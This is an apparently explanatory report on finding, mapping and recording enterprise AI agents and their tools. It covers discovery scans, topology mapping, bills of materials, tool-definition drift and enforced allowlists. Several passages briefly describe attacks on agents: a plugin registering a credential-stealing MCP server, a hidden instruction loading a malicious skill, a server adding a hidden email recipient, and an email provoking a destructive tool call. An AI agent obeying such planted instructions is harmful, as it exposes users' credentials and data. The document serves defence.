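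ServiceNow has done more to limit agents' authority. Its *Now Assist AI agents release notes* (2025) list role masking as new in Patch 4 of the Zurich release, and its *Define security controls for an AI agent* (2026) requires role masking for agents that run as dynamic users. An administrator with the right access can still override the requirement by ticking a box that allows all roles, which ServiceNow advises against.

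ServiceNow also changed the default for agents that have no access rule, so newly activated systems deny users access where earlier releases allowed it. Customers who upgrade an older system have to opt in to the change. Two companies on the same version can therefore have different defaults, so an inventory should record the actual setting. The new default wouldn't have prevented Costello's attack, because the administrator who triggered it was supposed to have access.

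AppOmni says ServiceNow removed the record agent used in the test after the October vulnerability report. At least one newer ready-made agent has more restrictive settings. ServiceNow's *Microsoft Teams team management AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that can create and delete workgroups in Microsoft Teams. The agent comes with no chat channel assigned, and agents from other companies can't use it unless an administrator allows them to.

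Upgrades can also change which agents respond to a request. In a post about an October 2025 release, Chen explained that customers who upgraded with the AI agents option selected would get a "fully agentic" Virtual Agent, which favours AI agents by default when it responds, and that they could not switch this mode off. The release also replaced the default language models. One customer replied that, after the upgrade, the same questions triggered irrelevant agents and accuracy fell from 80% to below 50%. This is a single complaint with no confirmed cause, but a diagram based on behaviour before such an upgrade may no longer be accurate afterwards.

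A diagram based on the settings should be more reliable. ServiceNow (2025) lists the tables where the product stores its teams, the agents in each team and the tools assigned to each agent. An administrator can export these tables, draw a connection in both directions between every pair of discoverable agents in a team, and attach the tools. The resulting graph shows what the agents could do. The administrator can compare it with the intended workflows and rebuild it whenever somebody publishes an agent or installs an upgrade. The product also logs which tools the agents have run, so the administrator can check which of the possible connections they have used.

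## What discovery scans find that registers miss

A register contains only the agents that somebody entered or that a platform recorded. ServiceNow's tables, for example, list only the agents on its own platform, but employees also run agents on laptops, in other vendors' products and on cloud servers. A discovery scan searches devices, accounts or network traffic for signs of agents missing from the register.

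In September 2026 the security company CrowdStrike announced that an unnamed Fortune 500 customer had approved 300 agents, then found 18,000 when it switched on CrowdStrike's discovery software. A few days earlier, *Going Deeper* (Trent, 2026) had described a puzzle from a reader who managed a company's Microsoft systems. One Microsoft console showed 122 connections over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), while another showed 5 MCP servers for the same company.

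It would be easy to read both gaps as counts of things that had escaped control, but neither gap measures that.

### What the numbers count

*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the 18,000 agents were on the customer's endpoints, meaning laptops and other devices connected to its network. The 18,000 included the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Kiro. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the 17,700 agents beyond the approved 300 were shadow agents, meaning agents running in an organisation without approval or registration.

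The missing breakdown matters because the two numbers may have different units. A company might approve a product once, while a scan counts every installation. If 6,000 developers each had three coding agents, the scan would report 18,000 agents, even if the company had approved all three products. The two counts can differ widely. Earlier in 2026, CrowdStrike's software had detected about 1,800 different AI applications across all its customers but nearly 160 million installations, according to Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon Update Makes the Endpoint the Hub for AI Security*.

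It is also unclear how many of the 18,000 were in use. Columbus calls them active, but CrowdStrike (2026) advertises an inventory of "every running and dormant agent".

CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in showing a large gap. It presented the figure on the opening slide of the keynote that launched Falcon Guardian, which SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026) describes as software that finds a company's agents and shuts down the unapproved ones. A customer chosen for that slide is unlikely to be typical. Large numbers of installations are still plausible. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites another vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed and 43% ran two or more AI coding environments. Those percentages don't show how many of the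 tools were approved.

The 122 Microsoft connections were in a catalogue of connectors, ready-made links between Microsoft's Copilot assistant and other services. Microsoft switches on its own connectors by default, so the list can be long even if almost nobody uses them. The 5 servers were those that Defender, Microsoft's security product, had already discovered and classified.

Both numbers can therefore be correct. The catalogue could include a connector that Defender hasn't detected because nobody has used it, and Defender could detect a server that was never in the catalogue. If each connection corresponds to one server, the two lists together contain between 122 and 127 servers, depending on how much they overlap. A server that a developer configured in a file on a laptop could be missing from both.

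Trent's reader also found 5 servers on Defender's own applications page, but this is probably not independent confirmation. Microsoft's documentation refers users from the dashboard's server list to Defender's application inventory for details, which suggests that the two pages display the same data. The dashboard also depends on which Microsoft security products the company has deployed, so a company with fewer of them may see a shorter list even if it has just as many servers.

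### Platform registries

Agent platforms keep records of the agents people build on them. Microsoft's Defender inventory, for example, includes agents from its Copilot Studio and Foundry and from some other companies' clouds. ServiceNow offers scheduled discovery across cloud platforms. According to its *Exploring AI Agent Topology Mapping* (2026), the software uses the customer's cloud credentials to find agents, models and prompts, then copies them into a configuration database.

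Registries record details that are hard to get from outside the platform, such as an agent's access settings, tools and knowledge sources, but they miss agents built elsewhere. ServiceNow's scans also can't cover cloud accounts they have no credentials for, and their results are only as recent as the last scheduled run.

Adding up the totals from several registries can overcount agents. According to Microsoft's *Review AI agent, model, and app inventory*, an agent built in Foundry and published to Microsoft 365 users appears in both the security dashboard and Foundry's inventory. Defender stores repeated snapshots of each agent, so counting the rows in its table counts some agents several times.

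### Credentials and identity logs

Identity logs record which accounts signed in and which applications received access tokens. They can reveal a connection that nobody registered, such as an old grant that lets a sales chatbot read a customer database.

Discovery scans are much less useful when an agent works through a person's account. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, told VentureBeat that agents are using the user's identity. If an employee's agent opens 400 customer records, the log may show only that the employee opened them. To attribute the requests to the agent, a security team would need other evidence, such as the name of the program that made them.

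Giving each agent its own identity would help distinguish its actions from its user's in logs. In a CrowdStrike demonstration that Columbus describes, Guardian found an engineer's Claude agent and automatically registered it with CrowdStrike's identity service. But nobody had decided to create that registry entry. A company that uses automatic registration needs a separate field for approval, or its shadow agents will become registered agents without any review.

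### Processes and files on endpoints

Software on a laptop can examine running programs, installed applications and configuration files. Microsoft says Defender can discover more than 20 types of local agent on managed Windows and macOS devices. For each agent, the inventory shows the device, the user, when Defender first detected the agent, whether the agent approves its own actions automatically, and any MCP servers Defender found in its configuration.

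Those configuration files matter because many MCP servers run on the same computer as the agent. The agent starts the server as a separate program and exchanges messages with it directly, so the messages never cross the company's network.

Scans that look for agents by product name miss the ones developers write themselves. Microsoft's list of supported agents includes Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw, but not a developer's own 40-line script. Endpoint software also can't examine a personal laptop that the company doesn't manage, or an agent that runs entirely in a vendor's cloud.

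### Network traffic

Network monitoring can find agents by the services they contact. Some products compare traffic with a catalogue of known services. Microsoft's catalogue lists more than 31,000 applications, according to Canale and Soulis, but it can't identify an application that isn't listed. Trent describes a newer Microsoft feature that recognises MCP messages by their format, so it can find a private server that no catalogue lists. To use this feature, an organisation has to install client software on its devices and let the service decrypt their traffic.

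Neither approach detects MCP servers that communicate only within one laptop. Both also miss agents that use a model stored on the device, unless those agents contact something else over the network. Traffic records usually don't show which program called a model provider, so an approved application and an unapproved script that call the same provider can look identical.

These limits are a good reason to combine methods, and CrowdStrike's marketing has moved in that direction. In September it called the endpoint "the only enforcement point with complete execution visibility". In November, its president said in the announcement of network inspection for Guardian that "one control point isn't enough" (CrowdStrike, 2026).

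### A test on one laptop

Canale and Soulis published the most detailed test of endpoint discovery in November 2026. They were particularly interested in agents that are not commercial products, which a search for product names will miss.

One source sorts agents and related software into nine classes: command-line coding agents, desktop agents, AI code editors, assistants inside ordinary editors, programs that run models locally, AI browsers, agent frameworks, home-made agents, and supporting software such as MCP servers. It also lists six kinds of evidence they can leave on a computer: the program's identity, its activity while running, its network connections, its installation records, its configuration, and its history.

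Claude Code left all six kinds of trace on the test laptop. A short Python script that imitated an agent left two: a connection to Anthropic's model service and a shell it had started, which is a program that runs typed commands.

An obvious way to find such scripts is to look for the behaviour, meaning any program that keeps an encrypted connection open and runs shell commands. Canale and Soulis argue that this can't work alone. Write β(p) for the behaviour of a program p, and ι(p) for its identity and the identity of the services it contacts. An agent a and an ordinary script b are "behavioural twins" if

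β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

If an agent and a script behave identically, a detector that uses only behaviour must classify them the same way. It therefore either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the script. How much this matters in practice depends on how many ordinary programs resemble agents this closely. There are probably many on a developer's laptop, since installing a software package can also involve downloading files and running shell commands. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that a detector with finer measurements, such as the timing of a model's streamed response, might do better than the simple rules they tested.

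Their own program, Agent Detector, checks both how a process behaves and which models and products it uses. Its main rule for home-made agents matches any process that is communicating with a model and has started a shell. It recognises models and products from a catalogue of 184 entries for model services and 39 tools. It is meant to run every hour, and it shows the user a notice about company policy instead of blocking the agent.

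The researchers wrote 12 synthetic agents. Most contacted real model services with invalid keys, so the services rejected the requests, and most ran harmless shell commands. The researchers also ran nine ordinary workloads, three of which were identical to agents except that they contacted services such as a package index. They repeated everything five times. The table shows the outcome in the majority of runs with a standard user's permissions.

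| Detection method | Agents found, of 12 | Ordinary workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Product file names | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, script-running programs only | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine package installation. Agent Detector's perfect score makes it look more reliable than it is, for reasons Canale and Soulis disclose. They had corrected the program after seeing its mistakes on some of the same cases. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and with administrator permissions it found 11 of the 12. With so few agents, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate extends down to 74%.

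Timing is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use Agent Detector. The test scans ran within seconds of each agent starting, while a company would scan once an hour. In a separate experiment, an agent called a model every ten seconds and closed its connection between calls. Agent Detector found it in 15 of 40 scans (38%) run at random moments.

Some providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector needs the laptop's DNS cache to recognise these providers. In tests with four such providers, it could no longer identify any of the connections after 295 seconds, although the agents were still connected. It also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop, and one that reached its model through an unfamiliar relay.

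Many agents read a list of MCP servers from a file inside a project's folder, such as `.mcp.json`. According to the paper, Agent Detector also misses these servers, because the tested catalogue covers only configuration files in the user's profile. It might still detect one that is running, since it recognised a standalone MCP server from its command line in every run, but an idle server would leave no entry. If the project file is in a shared code repository, everyone who works on the project could get the same unlisted server. A company can close part of this gap by searching its repositories for these files.

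### Possible connections and recorded calls

Finding the agents doesn't show which of them can influence one another. A configured topology, drawn from settings and source code, shows the connections the system permits, while an observed topology, drawn from recorded messages and tool calls, shows the connections that have been used.

Wang and colleagues built software that reads agent programs and produces a configured topology. In a test on 60 programs, it completed 59 and found a median of 28 connections per program, compared with medians of zero and two for two earlier tools. It works on source code written with five common frameworks, so it can't map a finished product such as Claude Code.

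*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MAScope, which infers the shape of a multi-agent system from records of its runs. A language model extracts relations from the agents' messages, such as one agent directing another or reading from a shared store, and ordinary software checks each relation against the message that supports it. MAScope then classifies the whole system as a chain of stages, a central coordinator with workers, a group of equals, or a shared message pool that agents read and write.

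MAScope identified the right shape in 798 of 851 existing records, or 93.8%. But each framework in that collection had only one shape, so the software could have been identifying the framework rather than the shape. The researchers therefore built all four shapes in one framework, with agent names that didn't reveal the shape. Accuracy fell to 76.5% over 408 records and was lowest for shared message pools, at 56.9%.

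That low score is discouraging for security teams, who would particularly want help finding the influence edges that a shared pool creates. The percentages also measure only whether MAScope named the overall shape correctly. It could correctly identify a central coordinator and still omit the connection that lets an outsider's text reach a payment tool. Liu and colleagues designed MAScope to diagnose failed tasks, where the general shape may be enough.

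Even perfect records would omit connections that nobody has used yet. Suppose the coordinator in a customer support system can send legal requests for erasure to an agent that deletes a customer's entire history. The company receives one such request in every 10,000 conversations. The chance that none appears in the first 5,000 conversations is

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.61.

A diagram drawn from those records would probably omit the most destructive path in the system. Keeping the records for longer would only help capture ordinary use. Customers rarely trigger this path, but an attacker would choose it on purpose. The configuration shows the path from the first day, just as ServiceNow's settings would show the default connections between agents in the same team.

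Other connections don't exist until the system runs. Microsoft (2025) describes a registry on Windows devices through which agents can discover and connect to tools and other agents. An agent's code might include a search of the registry without naming a tool. The code would then show that the agent can acquire tools, but a reader would need the record of the call to know which one it used.

CrowdStrike, a security vendor, staged two controlled demonstrations. In the first, Claude Code installed a plugin from a public repository, and the plugin registered a local MCP server that tried to steal credentials whenever the agent called a tool. A configuration scan from the previous day would have missed that server. In the second, a hidden instruction led an agent to load a malicious skill (a packaged set of instructions). CrowdStrike then searched its records and found 12 agents that had used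 the same skill. Responders need records of calls for this kind of search, because the configuration could at most have shown which agents were able to load the skill.

### Reconciling the lists

Reconciliation means comparing approved connections with configured and observed ones, then explaining every difference. Official guidance recommends doing something similar with agent registries.

The lists first need a common way to identify their entries. Trent recommends identifying a remote MCP server by its web address, and a local one by the command that starts it and its package or file path. Otherwise, a server that three developers have named "search", "web" and "research-tool" will look like three servers. Trent also recommends recording where each entry came from and keeping an entry if it appears in any source. Keeping only entries that appear in every source would discard those missing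 from the registers.

The team can then sort the connections by where they appear:

| Approved | Configured | Observed | What it probably means | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Someone is using an unapproved connection | Find the owner, then approve it or remove it |
| No | Yes | No | The connection is possible but has no recorded use | Remove it unless someone can justify it |
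| No | No | Yes | An agent made the connection at run time, or the configuration scan missed its source | Investigate promptly and correct the scan if necessary |
| Yes | Yes | No | The connection is rare, or the logs don't cover it | Check the logs and whether anyone still needs the access |
| Yes | No | Yes | The configuration scan is incomplete or out of date | Find where the connection is defined |
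| Yes | No | No | Someone removed the connection, or neither method covers it | Confirm that its credentials no longer work |

A "no" in the table can mean that the connection doesn't exist or that the scan couldn't check for it. Agent Detector's reports help readers distinguish the two by listing the sources the program couldn't read. Other scans should do the same, because finding no agents on a laptop with unreadable files is not evidence that the laptop has none.

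The date of the configuration also matters. An agent might make a call on Monday under settings that an administrator removes on Tuesday. If the team compares the call with Wednesday's configuration, it will wrongly conclude that the connection appeared at run time. Defender's repeated snapshots help because the team can look up the settings nearest to the time of the call.

A scan may find many differences from the register. Wang and colleagues' software reported 4,357 separate findings in the 238 programs it flagged as risky, about 18 each. A team can't investigate all of these at once, so it makes sense to start with unapproved connections between text from outsiders and tools that can send data, change records or run commands.

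### How often to compare

An agent can start, finish and disappear between two scans. If it runs continuously for L minutes and the company scans every T minutes, where L is less than T, the chance that a scan occurs while it is running is L/T. For an agent that runs for five minutes and a scan that runs hourly, the chance is 5/60, or about 8%. If the agent is as intermittent as the one in Canale and Soulis's experiment, the chance of finding it falls to about 3%.

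More frequent scans would help, and they needn't use much processor time. Agent Detector used about 0.4 seconds per scan, so scanning every minute would take roughly ten minutes of processor time a day. About five scans would run while the five-minute agent was active. If each scan independently had a 38% chance of detecting the agent, at least one would detect it about 90% of the time. But scanning every minute would still miss most agents that ran for only five seconds.

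For very short-lived agents, the company needs a record that the system creates when the agent starts. Canale and Soulis suggest continuous logs of new processes, network connections and name lookups, though they did not test this approach. Even those logs may not be enough for a multi-agent program, because several agents can run inside one process and the laptop's records might show only a single Python program. The program itself would have to record each agent it creates, along with the agent's parent, tools and credentials.

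The comparison can then run whenever a new agent or connection appears. Pillar Security's *Unmapped Inter-Agent Topology* recommends both alerts for new communication paths between agents and periodic reviews of the whole topology. The reviews are necessary because an alert based on activity won't reveal a dangerous path that nobody has used.

People can't realistically approve every agent if a program creates them within minutes. They could instead approve a template that limits the tools and permissions of any agent the program creates, and software could check each new agent against the template. This check should happen before the agent receives credentials, since an agent that runs for five minutes may have finished by the time someone reads an alert. At the Guardian launch, Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, likewise argued for enforcing limits in the infrastructure rather than relying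 on the agent's reasoning. A shadow agent that uses an employee's credentials could still avoid this check.

Companies also have to remove what they find. Canale and Soulis model the total number of unapproved scripts, automations and MCP servers, which they call artifacts. If X_t is the number in month t, then

X_{t+1} = (1 − δ + σφ)X_t + ρA_t.

Here δ is the share of artifacts that disappears each month, φ is the share that can create more artifacts without human involvement, and σ is how many each of those creates per month. A_t is the number of employees using unapproved agents, and ρ is how many artifacts each employee adds per month. If σφ is greater than δ, the total number of artifacts grows exponentially.

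Canale and Soulis illustrate their model with invented numbers. They set σφ to 0.10, which means existing artifacts add 10% to the stock each month. If 5% of artifacts disappear each month, the stock grows by 5% a month even before employees add anything. If 15% disappear, the total eventually settles at ten artifacts per employee. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, but a company can measure part of δ, the disappearance rate, by recording how many of the unapproved agents and servers found in one month are gone by the next.

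## What a bill of materials for agents should list

Once a company has found its agents and their tools, it has to decide what to record about each one. Software companies already use a similar document, the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the packages inside a program. When somebody discovers a flaw in a package, the company can search its SBOMs for every program that contains that package.

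*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) sets out a format that lists each package's name, version, type, licence, standard package address and hash. A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file, and it will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file.

A name and version are usually enough to describe a package, because the same version contains the same code wherever it runs. They are much less informative for a tool, because an agent's model reads the tool's description to decide when to use it. If the description of a refund tool changed from "Refunds an order" to "Refunds an order. Use whenever a customer is unhappy," the agent would probably pay out more refunds, even if the code stayed the same.

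A bill of materials should also list each tool's parameters, which are the values an agent fills in when it calls the tool. For example, a refund tool can send money to a thief if it accepts any bank account number instead of only refunding the original card. A tool's permissions often depend on the access token, which isn't part of the tool's package.

Other industries have had similar problems with the SBOM and have added fields to it. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes versions for hardware, cryptography and cloud services. Several researchers have now proposed versions for agents.

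### The Agent Bill of Materials

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, April 2026) proposed an Agent Bill of Materials. This bill keeps the SBOM's entries for ordinary packages and adds entries for the model, the prompt and the tools.

| Component | Required fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and provider; version | Hash of the model's weights, or a certificate from the provider; source of any fine-tuning data; method the developer used to align the model |
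| Prompt and memory | Hash of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions); who supplied the prompt | Hash of the agent's initial memory |
| Tool or MCP server | Name; version | Signature on the manifest, the file that describes the tools; date of the last security review |

Tool entries also have fields for a hash of the tool's program or manifest, and for permissions. In Chu's sample entry, a file manager has the permissions `read:/data` and `write:/tmp`, so a reviewer can see which folder it can change.

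The model's hash is optional partly because customers of closed models such as Claude or GPT can't access the weights. Chu suggests that the provider issue a certificate tying the model's name to a specific version of its service. The customer would still have to trust the provider, but could hold it to what the certificate states.

The Agent Bill of Materials is a concept, not an adopted standard. Chu published a schema and a program that checks records against it, but left the software for generating records to future work.

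A more serious gap for security review is that the format has no field for the text of a tool's description, its parameters, its owner or its credential. A hash of the manifest would show that the description had changed, but a reviewer can't tell from a hash whether the description is safe. "Write" is also a rather coarse permission for a refund tool, since it covers both a $5 refund and a $5,000 one.

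### The Semantic MCP-BOM

In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) propose a more complete record, the Semantic MCP-BOM. It lists each tool's description and parameters, and labels high-risk parameters such as recipients, web addresses and account numbers. It labels tools as sources, which bring in content, or sinks, which do something consequential with it, such as sending a message. It also records trust boundaries, any checks or approvals before an action, and whether the server keeps an audit log.

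The researchers tested the format on servers for email, documents and cryptocurrency. They built a vulnerable and a hardened version of each, then checked each version for four kinds of flaw: instructions hidden in descriptions, unrestricted high-risk parameters, missing audit logs and missing validation. Of the 24 resulting cases, 12 contained a flaw.

Records with only component names, or only parameter definitions, revealed none of the 12 flaws, while the full semantic record revealed all 12. The full record also raised false alarms in nine of the 12 cases without a flaw. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flaws found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.727. A checker that flagged every case would have scored 0.667. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the record can distinguish a safe server from an unsafe one.

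The zeros for the simpler records are also partly due to how the checker works. Its rule for unrestricted destinations only works if a label says which parameter is a destination. A human reviewer might well infer this from a parameter name like `recipient`.

Hao and Tan also calculate a risk score from each record:

residual risk = exposure × (1 − control coverage).

Exposure is a weighted count of a server's sensitive functions, and control coverage is the share of that exposure protected by controls such as validation or logging. The vulnerable email server had an exposure of 14 and coverage of 0.25, which left a residual risk of 10.5 (14 × 0.75). Hardening raised coverage to 0.70 and reduced the risk to 4.2. The researchers chose the weights by hand, and a lower score didn't always mean fewer successful attacks. For the document server, residual risk fell from 15.75 to 5.40, but the attack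 success rate rose from 8.3% to 25% in a small test of 36 runs. The rise may be chance, but a lower score in a company's records doesn't prove that its agents are safer.

I would still want these fields in an inventory.

 A reviewer can't question an unrestricted account number that the record never mentions, and can do so quickly if the record labels it.

### A complete record for a refund tool

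Neither format lists the person responsible for a tool or the systems that change when an agent uses it. *AgentRiskBOM* has fields for side effects and for an agent's owner. AWS's *Tool integration and management practices* describes registries that record each tool's owner and version, and AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* adds an expiry date for the security review.

The table combines these fields, plus one for the credential, in a record for a hypothetical refund tool. A retailer's support agent uses the tool, which runs on a payment provider's server.

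| Field | Entry | Source of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and server | `issue_refund` on `payments-mcp` | Chu |
| Version | 2.4.1 | Chu |
| Hash and signature | Hash of the approved manifest; payment provider's signature | Chu |
| Permissions | Read orders; create refunds | Chu |
| Security review | Last review 2 November 2026; expires 2 February 2027 | Chu; AWS for the expiry |
| Description | "Refunds a paid order to the original payment method." | Hao and Tan |
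| Parameters | Order number, amount, reason | Hao and Tan |
| High-risk parameters | Amount | Hao and Tan |
| Source or sink | Both: it moves money, and it returns order notes that customers can write | Hao and Tan |
| Trust boundary | Requests leave the retailer's network for the provider's server | Hao and Tan |
| Checks and approvals | Server rejects refunds above the order's value; a manager approves any above $100 | Hao and Tan |
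| Owner | Head of payments | AWS |
| Credential | OAuth token in the payments vault; can create refunds but not other transfers; payments team can revoke it | What Drift's customers had to find out |
| Downstream systems | Payment provider, accounting ledger, stock records, customer emails | *AgentRiskBOM*, as side effects |
| Reversibility | Costly: the retailer would have to ask the customer to pay again | Chu, from a proposed action log |
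| Audit log | Payments log, with the agent, user, order, amount, approver and a hash of this record | Hao and Tan; Chu for the hash |

The credential entry lists where the token is and who can revoke it because the companies that used Drift needed those details. The owner has to fill in the downstream systems because someone reading the tool's code would find the payment provider but probably not the ledger or the stock records.

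Chu rates the reversibility of each logged action as revertible, costly or irrevocable. A tool's record needs one rating for everything the tool can do, so it makes sense to rate it by its worst case. If `issue_refund` could pay into any bank account, it would be rated irrevocable.

The hash in the audit log links each refund to the record in force at the time. If the approval limit rises from $100 to $500 in December, an investigator can still check whether a $300 refund needed a manager's approval when it was issued.

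Agents also use skills, which are packaged instructions. CrowdStrike demonstrated that an attacker could poison them. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a similar record for skills that lists a content hash, permissions and dependencies in a format that existing vulnerability software can read.

### How many tools change things

Completing 16 fields for hundreds of tools is a lot of work, so a company might reasonably start with the tools that change something. These "action" tools appear to be a growing share of usage, rising by one measure from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

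The figure comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of the 177,436 public tools that Surapani and colleagues also cite. A language model classified the tools by whether they read data (perception), analyse it (reasoning) or modify something outside the agent (action). Human validators agreed with 81% of its classifications in a sample.

"Usage" here means downloads, not tool calls. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers in the study, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has nine action tools and one reading tool, a download adds nine action uses, even if the agent uses only the reading tool. The data also leave out most remotely hosted servers, such as the one in the refund example. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

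The study shows that developers increasingly download servers that can change things, but not that 65% of what agents do is change things. Action tools made up only 36% of the tools available, so the number published doesn't fully explain their share of downloads.

General-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer drove much of the increase. These are hard to inventory because a browser tool's downstream systems include every website where the user is logged in. For such a tool, an enforced list of the sites it may visit is probably more useful than an attempt to list everything it could affect.

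### Deriving capabilities from code and behaviour

Software can fill in part of the record. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, which uses two methods to work out what an MCP server can do.

Static analysis searches the server's Python code and tool descriptions for patterns such as `subprocess.run`, which indicates that the server can run commands, and `open(..., 'w')`, which indicates that it can write files. Dynamic analysis runs the server in an isolated container and sends it hostile inputs, while a monitor in the operating system records the commands, files and network connections the server uses. The program then converts both kinds of evidence into a list of capabilities and a risk score.

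The researchers ran the static analysis on 491 samples from MCPTox, which is based on 45 real servers and collects attacks that hide instructions in tool descriptions. The analysis flagged 367 samples, or 74.7%. The paper also reports a 100% detection rate, but only for samples with explicit signs of a capability, the ones the program is designed to match.

They then tried both methods on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Static analysis flagged both Python servers and none of the seven JavaScript ones, because it doesn't yet support JavaScript. Dynamic analysis flagged all nine.

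The perfect dynamic result doesn't establish that the monitor detected the servers' flaws. Five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from prompt injection to outdated packages. The monitor may have been responding to something that all these servers do when they run. The test included no harmless servers, so it can't rule this out.

Even an accurate scan would leave much of the refund record blank. The program's capabilities include "outbound network access", which describes a refund request and a weather lookup equally well. The retailer also can't run either analysis on the payment provider's server, since it has neither the code nor control of the machine. Capability scans are more useful for checking a developer's claims about a local server. For example, a scan might show that a tool recorded as read-only writes files, which would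 need investigation.

### When a tool changes after approval

Suppose that in March a company approves a connector to its customer database. The connector has two tools, `search_customers` and `read_customer`, so the reviewer records it as read-only. In June, the connector's publisher adds a third tool, `update_customer`. The next time the agent's software requests the tool list, it receives all three and offers them to the model. If the connector's token already allowed changes to the database, the new tool works immediately, but the inventory still lists the connector as read-only.

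A malicious change to a tool after approval is called a "rug pull". *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warns that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. Most changes are probably ordinary development, but a reviewer would also want to know about well-meant changes, such as one involving `update_customer`.

Changes are common, though estimates vary widely. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the whole public MCP registry in August 2026 and found that 51.1% of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description, packages or web address. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed the registry for 89 days. According to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), it found that only 8.6% of 19,099 servers ever rewrote their descriptions and that the most active 5%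 made 61% of all changes.

The two results are compatible because Kraishan counted more kinds of change over nearly a year and left out servers with a single version. The 51.1% is equivalent to about 21% of all 21,643 servers in the registry.

Kraishan also found 370 servers that had kept the same name but moved their remote address to a different host. Some may only have switched hosting companies, but an agent that connected to one of them would send its data somewhere new. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the study couldn't count how many connectors had gained a write action. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1% by the latest versions.

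### What a hash detects and what it misses

A company can detect changes to a tool's definition by calculating a hash when it approves the tool:

h = SHA-256(name, description, parameters).

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. Each time the agent's software receives the tool list, it recalculates each tool's hash and blocks any tool whose hash differs from the approved one.

This would catch a new `mode: write` parameter on `read_customer`. It could still miss the June update, because the definitions of the two approved tools haven't changed. To catch `update_customer`, the company has to hash the complete list or block any tool without an approved hash.

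A valid signature on the manifest shows that someone with the publisher's key signed it, so checking the signature exposes tampering by outsiders. But the publisher, or an attacker who steals the key, can also sign a changed version. The company therefore needs to compare the manifest's content with the previous version as well as verify the signature.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* recommends tying approval to exact content in this way and regularly checking every server. Checking only the servers that have changed often would miss changes in the others.

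None of this helps if the provider of a remote service replaces the code but keeps the same name, description and parameters, which it can do at any time. With a local server, the company can hash the program itself.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools (12%) stopped matching their recorded responses, even though the researchers had fixed the version numbers. Nothing suggests these changes were malicious, but a hash of a tool's definition would have missed any change in behaviour that left the definition the same.

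The proposed solution, ProbeID, tests the tool's behaviour. When a company approves a tool, ProbeID sends the tool a set of test inputs and stores the responses. Later it secretly picks some of those inputs, sends them again and compares the answers, ignoring details that always vary, such as timestamps. If the answers differ too much, it blocks the tool.

How well this works depends on whether the test inputs trigger the changed behaviour. If a change affects a share p of the inputs, and ProbeID picks m of them independently, the chance that it misses the change is

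(1 − p)^m.

If a change affects 5% of inputs, 32 tests would miss it about 19% of the time, and 64 tests about 4% of the time. If no stored input triggers the change, running more tests with those inputs won't detect it. Chen and colleagues found this with two tools whose altered versions passed every time.

In an experiment with a working agent, the checks reduced the number of tasks that received corrupted tool data from 15 of 16 to 9. The agent's success rate was the same with and without the checks, so a company that only monitored task completion wouldn't have noticed the corruption.

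ProbeID also can't detect a side effect that leaves the response unchanged. Chu describes how a compromised Postmark MCP server added a hidden recipient to outgoing emails. If the agent still received an ordinary confirmation, comparing responses would not have revealed the change. Every test of the refund tool would also pay out real money, so the retailer would need a test account. A malicious server might detect that account and process its refunds normally.

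### From a list to a condition of connection

An inventory doesn't protect a system by itself, because agents don't consult it before calling a tool. Even an accurate record of `update_customer` wouldn't stop anyone from calling that tool. AWS warns that if a registry is only a static document, agents go on finding and using tools that nobody has reviewed.

An allowlist is a list that software enforces by refusing whatever isn't on it. In AWS's five-level maturity model, a shared list whose enforcement depends on reviewers' discipline is level two. At level four, a gateway between the agents and their tools checks every call and refuses any that the policy doesn't allow. AWS sells such a gateway, so the ranking favors its own product, but the distinction between enforcement by reviewers and enforcement by software applies to any vendor's product.

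Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, sets out a way to make the list a condition of connection. The proposal dates from May 2026, and Metere's company, Enclawed, sells software that uses it. Before an agent's software calls a tool, it makes two checks:

1. It downloads a signed document from the server, which states the server's identity and how sensitive the data it handles may be. The software verifies the signature against a fixed set of trusted keys, and checks that the permitted sensitivity is high enough for the task.
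2. It looks for the tool on a list that the company has approved for that server. If the tool isn't there, the software refuses the call before anything reaches the network.

The software logs its decisions in a form that reveals later tampering. In Metere's main example, an agent is allowed to use Gmail tools to search messages and create drafts. If a malicious email causes it to call `delete_everything`, the call fails, even if Google's server offers that tool.

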